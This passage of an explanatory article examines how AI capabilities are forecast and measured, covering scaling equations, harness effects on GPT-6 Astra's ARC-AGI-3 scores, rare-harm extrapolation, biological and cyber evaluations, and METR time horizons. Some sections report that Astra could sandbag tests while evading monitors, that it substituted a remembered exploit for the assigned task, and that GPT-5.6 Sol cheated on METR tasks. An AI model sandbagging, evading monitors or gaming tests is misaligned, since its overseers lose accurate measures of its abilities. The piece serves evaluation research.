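The inequality is true, but it doesn't justify their claim that more inputs can only improve the accuracy of predictions. The inequality applies to a forecaster who already knows how Y depends on the inputs. A real forecaster has to estimate this from a limited number of training runs, and each new input adds constants to estimate. With few runs, an equation with more inputs can easily forecast worse than one with fewer. Even a correct value can mislead when another input is missing. For example, GPT-5's true training compute would have misled a forecaster whose equation left out post-training.

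The researchers tested their equation on nine language tasks and 23 image tasks, again by predicting held-out results. It was the most accurate on eight of the language tasks and 14 of the image tasks. The usual equation for loss, with one term for model size and one for data, was not the most accurate on any task.

The researchers made three of the rival equations by removing parts of the structure from their own. They prove that, with enough breaks, all four can approximate the same curves to any desired accuracy. But on a language task with three changing inputs, the typical error was about 0.8% for the full equation and 1.5% for the best of the other three, which suggests that flexibility is not all that matters.

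The full equation does better because it restricts how the inputs combine. For example, a learning rate that is too high adds a separate harmful effect, so performance can improve and then worsen as the rate rises. The alternatives could produce the same pattern, but their form did not require it outside the fitted range. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed structure as well as the data, and this dependence is a measurable form of structural uncertainty.

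The size of the advantage is less certain. On some image tasks the winner and the runner-up were almost tied, and in one case a rival won by 1.46% to 1.47%. On eight of the nine language tasks, the most complete rival is the same as the full equation, so the comparison included only two of the stripped-down rivals. The researchers also based the equation's structure on regularities they had seen in scaling curves, so its advantage may be smaller on a kind of curve that nobody has studied yet.

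### A simulation without noise

The paper's last experiment tests how far ahead even a good equation can predict. It uses a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 bits, and the network has to learn whether a particular four of them contain an odd or an even number of ones, without being told which four. There are 91,390 possible sets of four, and knowing three of the right bits gives no better accuracy than guessing. For the first few hundred training steps, neither the loss nor the error rate visibly improves.

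The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers trained small networks of different widths on the puzzle, with so much data that no network needed to see the same examples twice.
2. They averaged the results of more than 100 runs at each point. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other random choices.
3. They fitted their equation to some of the points and used it to predict others farther out. The predictions were accurate, despite the long stretch without visible progress.
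4. They then treated the fitted equation as if it were the truth and used it to generate new points with no noise at all. These points stand for the averages that a researcher would get from infinitely many runs.
5. They fitted the equation again, this time to noiseless points, and tested how far it could extrapolate.

Even without noise, the equation extrapolated past a break only if the break was close enough to the convex hull of the points used for fitting. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. The location of the points mattered more than their number. In a separate test, the researchers varied the number of points from nine to 900, and a small number was enough for an accurate forecast.

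This simulation is direct evidence that more data of the same kind may not help. Repeating the same runs removes chance variation, and in this case the repeats removed all of it. The forecaster also had the right equation, which nobody has for a frontier model. Only the constants were unknown, yet those describing a distant break still could not be recovered. Parameter uncertainty usually shrinks as data accumulate, but here it remained, as in an identification problem.

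The simulation demonstrates a practical limit that no budget for repeated runs would remove, though it is not quite an identification problem in Manski's strict sense. If the number of breaks is known, exact values from before a break would in principle determine the constants, but the necessary differences are extremely small. At a tenth of the distance to the sharp break in the earlier table, the curve differs from a flat line by one part in a hundred billion. At a hundredth of the distance, the difference is too small to show up in ordinary computer arithmetic. If the number of breaks is unknown, a forecaster can always add another beyond the last data point without noticeably changing the fit.

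It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models, since the networks were tiny and the puzzle was chosen because it hides progress. Caballero and colleagues give no general figure for how close to a break the measurements must be to predict it, and this must depend on how sharp the break is. A developer planning a run three times larger than its last one may already have measurements near the next break, or there may be no break in between. At least for a sharp break, the developer cannot tell which from the results so far. The experiment covers only fits to the same measurements at other scales, so another kind of evidence might still give a warning.

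### Identical settings with two outcomes

Averages over many runs can also hide large differences between the runs. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for every model size. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between, although all had the same settings and training data.

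As the models grew, the most common result jumped suddenly from failure to success. The share of successful runs rose more gradually. In an invented example, a run that succeeds scores 80, a run that fails scores 0, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 8 | 24 | 40 | 56 | 72 |
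| Most likely score of one run | 0 | 0 | 0 or 80 | 80 | 80 |

A developer that trains one model at each of the first two sizes has a 63% chance of seeing both score zero. If it trains 20 models at the first size alone, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one succeed, and would then know that the ability was within reach. More data of the same kind would help a great deal here, because the forecaster was missing the results of runs that nobody had made. With only one run at each size, a gradual change in the odds of success looked like a sudden jump.

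Transformers with only one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared abruptly at a certain minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Even with hundreds of runs below that minimum, a forecaster would have seen only failures.

The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by its worst token loss, a continuous measure, so strict scoring did not cause them. They also remained in a test on real language models. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into those that scored near zero, because they had not learned the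 answer format, and those that scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The larger model learned the format every time. The training losses of the smaller model's runs formed a single smooth group, so they did not show the split.

More of the right training data does not always remove the split either. In a third experiment, models could learn either the correct English rule for turning statements into questions or a shortcut rule. Some runs learned the shortcut even when all the other training sentences favoured the correct rule.

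If a frontier model's results split this way, they would be hard to forecast, because developers can't afford to train such a model 80 times to measure the odds. If they could learn the odds from smaller models, the best forecast might be a 70% chance of a score near 80 and a 30% chance of one near zero. Forecasting the average of 56 would be misleading, since almost no run would get that score. Nobody has shown that frontier models split this way. The larger Qwen model did not split on the mixture that divided the smaller one, but a large model may split on a harder task that it can only just learn.

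### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Forecasters who cannot train larger models may still be able to estimate where a sudden jump in performance will occur. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes the jump on that task appear in weaker models. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker ones. By measuring how the jump moves as the number of examples falls, they could estimate where it would occur without fine-tuning, when models see only a few examples in the prompt.

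They described the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The researchers estimated all the constants together from many fine-tuned models, then set D equal to the number of examples in the prompt. They fitted the equations to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that still scored at or very near chance, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the jump began.

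To see how early a forecast could succeed, they left out the more advanced checkpoints. The last column below converts the result into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year.

| Task | How far ahead, in compute | Equivalent growth in the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3x | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9x | 10 months |
| CoLA | 2.3x | 6 months |
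| CommonsenseQA | 1.9x | 5 months |

OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's programming scores across a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, but on problems that its small models could sometimes solve. Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which small models' ordinary scores contain almost no information. The GSM8K figure also slightly overstates their method's success, because one forecast between two successful ones narrowly missed.

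The researchers also made one forecast for a harder task, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models scored almost zero on it, even with 70 billion parameters. From fine-tuned versions, the researchers predicted that the jump would most likely come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this, and testing a larger model trained on different data would not settle it, because the forecast applies to models trained on Llama 2's data.

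The flat scores of ordinary small models are consistent with a jump at any larger scale, or with no jump at all. The method reduces this structural uncertainty by adding scores from fine-tuned models, which rule out many of those possibilities. However, the forecast then depends on a second assumed equation, for how fine-tuning moves the jump, and replacing log D with D in that equation made the forecasts worse. The researchers did not know why fine-tuning moves the jump. It may speed up a change that more pre-training would have caused, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. Zhao and colleagues take the result to suggest that small models may have the capacity for a task but see too few examples of it in ordinary training.

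Snell and colleagues doubted whether the method would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills, or for models trained in very different ways. The method also requires naming the task in advance and collecting examples of it. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that we probably don't know all the tasks language models can perform, and nobody can fine-tune a model on an ability they haven't thought of.

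## How prompting, tools and test design change measured ability

A developer can test a finished model and still not know how capable it is, because test results also depend on elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing time that the testers use). OpenAI calls the test results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a "lower bound", because better prompts, more fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal abilities that the tests missed.

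### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must discover by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software supporting the model) and 99.9% with another.

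The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize tested Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

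| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At high effort, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the other, so its effect on Astra's score depends on the harness. More effort did not always help, since Astra did worse at low effort than with none.

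Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

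### Is elicitation a missing variable?

Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

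A forecaster who had not thought about harnesses was missing a variable. After July 2026, anyone could add it to the forecast, but they would also have needed to know how much it would affect a new model, and Sol's result was a poor guide to that. Sol's score nearly tripled with the better settings, from 13.3% to 38.3%, but tripling Astra's 62.7% would give an impossible 188%. If the better settings instead multiply the odds by a constant, as on an S-curve, the factor for Sol was about 4 (from 0.133/0.867 to 0.383/0.617). The same factor would take Astra from 62.7% to 87%. Astra actually scored 98.6% at maximum effort, which implies a factor of about 42.

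This comparison is rough, because Sol's figures come from the public games and Astra's from a partly private set, and the score is not a simple share of right answers. Still, it suggests that the harness was first a missing variable and then a source of structural uncertainty, because forecasters knew that it mattered but had no equation for how much it would help the next model.

The effect of a harness is hard to separate from the effect of training. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes it tests them under unfamiliar conditions. A model trained differently might lose less performance. Outsiders would therefore need to know something about a developer's post-training to forecast how much a harness will help, and developers often don't disclose this.

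### Forecasts for agents at two levels of elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues tried to deal with elicitation by making two forecasts. They first compared six methods on past models. Two of these are one-step methods, which fit an S-curve directly from training compute or release date to a benchmark score. The other four are two-step methods, which go through a general measure of ability:

z = c·x + d

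score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g·z + h)))

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of compute, z is the general measure, and c, d, g and h are fitted constants. The researchers tried two versions of z. One, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers fitted the first equation only to models that were the best of their time, and the second to all models.

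These were the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points:

| Starting from | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

For agents, the researchers chose the method that forecasts from release date through Elo. Although it came second in the test, they chose it because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark results needed for PC-1. The researchers had little evidence of how well the method forecasts over long periods, since some of their test windows were only two months long.

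None of the six methods has a term for elicitation. To show how much elicitation matters, Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using a simple scaffold with three tools and a 50-message limit. The model solved about 33% of the problems, compared with 62.2% when it used the best public scaffold. The researchers therefore fitted one curve to results from their simple scaffold and another that also included the best public results.

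For January 2026, the forecasts were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation (55% and 85% elsewhere in the paper). The high-elicitation forecast reached 90% in March 2026, and the low-elicitation forecast reached it in January 2028. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the January 2026 forecasts were much closer, at 55% and 66%. The researchers thought this was because people had put less work into eliciting good results on those tasks. If so, the gap between the two forecasts partly reflects past human effort and could widen without any change in the models.

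Anthropic reported about 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the best published scores at the time. This score is much closer to the high forecast than to the low one, but it doesn't show that the low forecast was wrong. Testing that forecast would require running the same simple scaffold on the newer models.

The benchmark itself also had flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These made up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct code for every problem but failed all of the flawed tests would score about 84%, so the forecast of 87% may have been higher than a model could score through ability alone. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems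 in training, which could have raised their scores. Because the flawed tests lowered scores and exposure in training could have raised them, the six-point difference between 81% and 87% is weak evidence about the forecasting method.

### More reinforcement learning and more time per answer

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they excluded models trained to reason at length before answering. Forecasting such models also requires estimating how performance depends on the amount of reasoning training and on how long the model reasons.

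For the training, Khatri and colleagues used this S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on it, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices of training method change the ceiling, while others mainly change how quickly the model approaches it. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore be worse in a long one. Suppose two methods start at 20% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and M = 10, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and M = 40. After 10 units of compute, the first leads 40% to 32%, but after 100 units, the second leads 63% to 56%.

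The developer can estimate these constants from its own runs, although Cheng and colleagues' results show that early training may not reveal whether there is a ceiling. Outsiders usually have only the finished model's score.

Computing time per answer has brought large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science, as Bengio and colleagues report. The benefit is easiest to calculate when the extra time goes into independent attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

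1 − (1 − p)^k

Predicting how much repeated attempts will raise a model's benchmark score requires its success rate on each problem, not just its average score. If a model scores 10% because it has a 10% chance on every problem, 20 attempts will solve about 88% of them. If it scores 10% because it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, 20 attempts will still solve 10%. These success rates are the missing data, and a tester can measure them by running each problem many times. Someone also has to recognise which attempt is right, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a research plan.

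A single longer attempt is harder to forecast than repeated independent attempts. The model can use its earlier steps to choose later ones, so the formula for independent attempts does not apply. With the Standard harness, Astra's scores dropped from no effort to low effort, then rose steadily as effort increased further. These results came from one benchmark, so they don't rule out a regular relation between effort and score on others. But a forecaster who fitted a curve to Astra's scores with one harness would have learned almost nothing about its scores with the other.

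### Forecasting rare behaviour

Repeated use can also bring out behaviour that a developer doesn't want. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still comply once in a hundred thousand tries. Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public may send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from small tests to forecast behaviour at the scale of public use.

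They begin with p, the probability that one particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it even when an ordinary test finds nothing, either by asking the same question many times or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a specified harmful answer. The researchers convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a small number of possible shapes for the upper end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Under this assumption, for large n,

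log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b

The method estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then solves for Q at a larger n. This means each tenfold increase in n reduces −log p for the worst of n queries by the same proportion.

For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred succeeds once in a million tries, and the worst in a thousand succeeds once in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. It shrinks by another third at each further step:

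| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | −6 | −4 | −2.67 | −1.78 |
| Chance for the worst query | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 464 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested a thousand queries would probably have seen no harmful answer, but could expect someone sending 100,000 to find a query that produces one about once in 60 tries. Risk can also add up across many queries even if none is that likely to produce a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance, this chance is 63%.

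Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was about fiftyfold (1.7 powers of ten). Some of the misses must have been very large, although they mostly concerned tiny probabilities. Underestimates do more harm in safety work, and the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

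The forecast assumes that the test is large enough for its ten worst queries to show the true shape of the distribution's upper end, that the model and its settings stay the same, and that real users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. More testing would help with the first assumption, but a test before release cannot establish how users will behave afterwards. People who want harmful answers will change their queries when the first ones fail, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. The researchers who made the forecast checked their method on at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from a test of a thousand queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

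### Refused questions and remembered answers

Safety training creates a different kind of gap in the data. When a model refuses a biology question, the tester doesn't learn whether it knew the answer. Astra often refused when OpenAI gave it 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI set its warning level at 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

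Astra answered 63% correctly. OpenAI also calculated a score of 90% by counting all refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. These are the lowest and highest scores Astra could have got if it had answered every question fully, so the method resembles Manski's bounds. The warning level lies between the two scores. The percentages imply 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 missing. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI on other questions, excludes refusals from its scores. Doing the same here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, but this assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused.

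A developer can fill this gap by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did in its tests for the most serious biological risks. Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, though this does not show that it does so unprompted. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed as a result. In Rubin's terms, such scores would be missing not at random, because the model would hide its ability most where that ability was greatest.

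Other flaws in tests make a model look more capable than it is. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memory cannot explain the whole improvement.

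### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a score free of these problems is only indirect evidence of what people can do with a model. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested novices directly by having 153 of them attempt laboratory work with or without AI models from mid-2025. With AI, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% without it.

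These percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 better. The trial is strong evidence that those models would not have let most novices succeed, but it is consistent with AI nearly doubling a low success rate.

The trial's result is also consistent with the companies' caution, since they had said only that they could not rule out meaningful help. The tests and the trial measured different things. A written test can show that a model knows how to fix a failed experiment, but a novice using the model also has to notice the problem, describe it well and carry out the advice by hand. There is no established equation for converting one result into the other. More trials could help establish one, but they take months, and developers may have released better models by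 the time the results appear.

Astra, for example, scored 56% on a test of virology troubleshooting, on which 36 human experts had averaged 22%. OpenAI treats the model as having High biological capability as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion. The trial of mid-2025 models can't establish whether Astra has that capability, because Astra was released more than a year later.

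### Why OpenAI changed Astra's cyber rating

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model reaches its Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

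On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, citing preliminary tests from the previous few days and expert opinion. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

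The two conditions were the same on 7 August and 1 September, so OpenAI did not reach the new rating by changing the threshold. OpenAI attributes the change to more evidence and additional evaluations. The second version of ExploitBench, for example, includes flaws disclosed as late as August, so OpenAI probably completed it after the first announcement. The standard of proof also differed, because a company needs only suggestive results to say that it cannot rule out a capability, but needs successful demonstrations to say that a model has it.

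OpenAI's experts set Astra to work attacking a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra found a previously unknown flaw and used it to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

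The rating still required judgement, because the first condition refers to "many" systems and these were two. Irregular, an outside company that worked with OpenAI, got more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the hardest challenges.

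The two groups also elicited Astra's abilities differently. OpenAI's experts gave it web access, a very high effort setting and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The targets differed too, so the published results do not show how much of the disagreement comes from elicitation. Running both set-ups on the same targets would show how much elicitation contributes.

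## Statistical tests for telling the two apart

A disagreement like the one over Astra can come from missing data or from structural uncertainty. Four tests help show which is the main problem in a forecast.

| Test | Result that suggests missing data | Result that suggests structural uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out the largest or latest models | Errors are small, or fall on both sides | Errors fall on one side and grow with distance |
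| Add more data of the same kind | Rival forecasts move together | Rival forecasts stay apart |
| Add a candidate variable | Errors on held-out models shrink | Errors on held-out models remain |
| Fit rival equations to the same data | The rivals give nearly the same forecast | The rivals fit equally well but give different forecasts |

A forecaster can test an equation by fitting it to the smaller or older models and then predicting the held-out results of the largest or latest ones. The held-out models should not be picked at random, because a random model usually has neighbours on both sides, and predicting it takes no extrapolation. One success can be luck. If a forecaster tries 20 bad equations, and each has a 10% chance of landing near the one held-out result, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. A failure is also hard to interpret, since a missing variable and a changed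 relationship can produce the same error. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters of general AI have few resolved forecasts to check their methods against.

If only the equation's constants are uncertain, quadrupling the amount of the same kind of data, such as repeated runs or extra test questions, should halve the margin of error. But that margin is calculated by assuming the equation is right, so it shrinks just as fast when the equation is wrong. Forecasters can also reject an equation too early when the data are at fault, as happened with scaling laws in poorly tuned small models. Or they can keep collecting repeats that cannot help, as in the simulation where even noiseless results did not reveal a distant break.

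Adding a variable always makes an equation fit the existing results at least as well, so only held-out results can test whether the variable improves prediction. In a straight-line fit to results from ten models, adding one useless variable removes on average one-eighth of the squared error, and adding four removes half. A variable can also improve held-out predictions because it correlates with something else, as release date does with compute and efficiency.

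Fitting rival equations shows how much the forecast depends on its assumed form, but the result depends on which equations the forecaster includes. Three similar curves will give similar forecasts even if all are wrong, and anyone can invent an absurd curve that fits past data but gives a different forecast. Noisy data also let more curves fit, so differences between the forecasts can reflect a lack of good data rather than structural uncertainty.

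### Splitting the variance

A forecaster with several models can calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between them. If model k has weight wₖ and predicts an average outcome μₖ with variance σₖ², the combined forecast is μ = Σ wₖμₖ.

If model k is right, the distance between the outcome y and the combined forecast has two parts:

y − μ = (y − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(y − μₖ)(μₖ − μ). The cross term averages zero, because under model k the outcome is as far above μₖ as below it on average. That leaves σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)². Averaging over the models gives

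total variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the variance within models and the second is the variance between them. Rubin's formula for multiple imputation has nearly the same form, with filled-in values in place of models.

If three equally weighted models predict scores of 40%, 60% and 90%, each with a standard error of 5 points, the combined forecast is 63.3%. The variance within models is 25, and the variance between them is about 422 (the average of 23.3², 3.3² and 26.7²), which is 94% of the total.

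| | Original data | Four times the data | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each model | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Variance within models | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Variance between models | 422 | 422 | 422 |
| Total standard deviation | 21.1 | 20.7 | 20.5 |

Quadrupling the data reduces the total by less than half a point. The table assumes that the extra data do not change the three weights, which is true if all three models fit the new data equally well. A single result from a larger AI model could change the weights and reduce the total far more.

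The calculation understates the forecaster's ignorance if all the models are wrong, because it measures only the disagreement among the listed models. Removing the model that predicts 90% cuts the total standard deviation from 21.1 to 11.2 points, although the forecaster has learned nothing. Or suppose three models all leave out the harness and predict 58%, 60% and 62%. With the same standard errors, the total standard deviation is 5.3 points. If a better harness then raises the actual score to 98%, the forecast misses by more than seven standard deviations.

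### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend to try these tests on comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can score them.

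METR gives each model several attempts at each task and fits an S-curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about a tenth of h if β is 0.6. METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

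The tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task in a large family gets less weight. To estimate the margin of error, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts from its results and refits the curve each time.

By early 2026, few test tasks were still difficult for the models. The suite that METR introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take at least eight hours, including five that take at least 16. People had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the others take. METR described the suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

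The model most affected at first was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee writes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the method's main authors had already complained that many people overstate the method's precision.

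### What changes the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow and raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It then tested its other assumptions. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, reports these estimates for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
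| Success assumed on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The drop to 9 hours is odd, because a model that never failed a short task would be better than the real Opus 4.6. The cause is that the S-curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fit can only account for the failures by making the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The error would matter less if there were enough long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve.

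METR tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR also held out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The best method gave every model's curve the same steepness, but several others did about as well. This test couldn't show which curve is right for tasks of a hundred hours, because the held-out families were within the suite's range of lengths.

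The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve, and often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Most of the drop for Opus 4.6 on private tasks came from leaving out a few public research-engineering tasks on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. So for this model's current horizon, missing data seem to be the larger problem, and more long tasks would help.

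The recorded task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. Tasks that appear to be the longest are more likely to be overestimates, just as the top score in an exam is more likely to include some luck. This makes the estimated horizons of the best models too long.

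To correct for noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This extrapolation goes beyond the data, and METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%. When it capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Better timings would not have settled the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic agent software, and METR's June 2026 post on Sol explains that the result depends heavily on how testers treat those attempts. R&D World gives the three values:

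| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The middle value has a wide interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the cheating removed the results for several long tasks. METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement.

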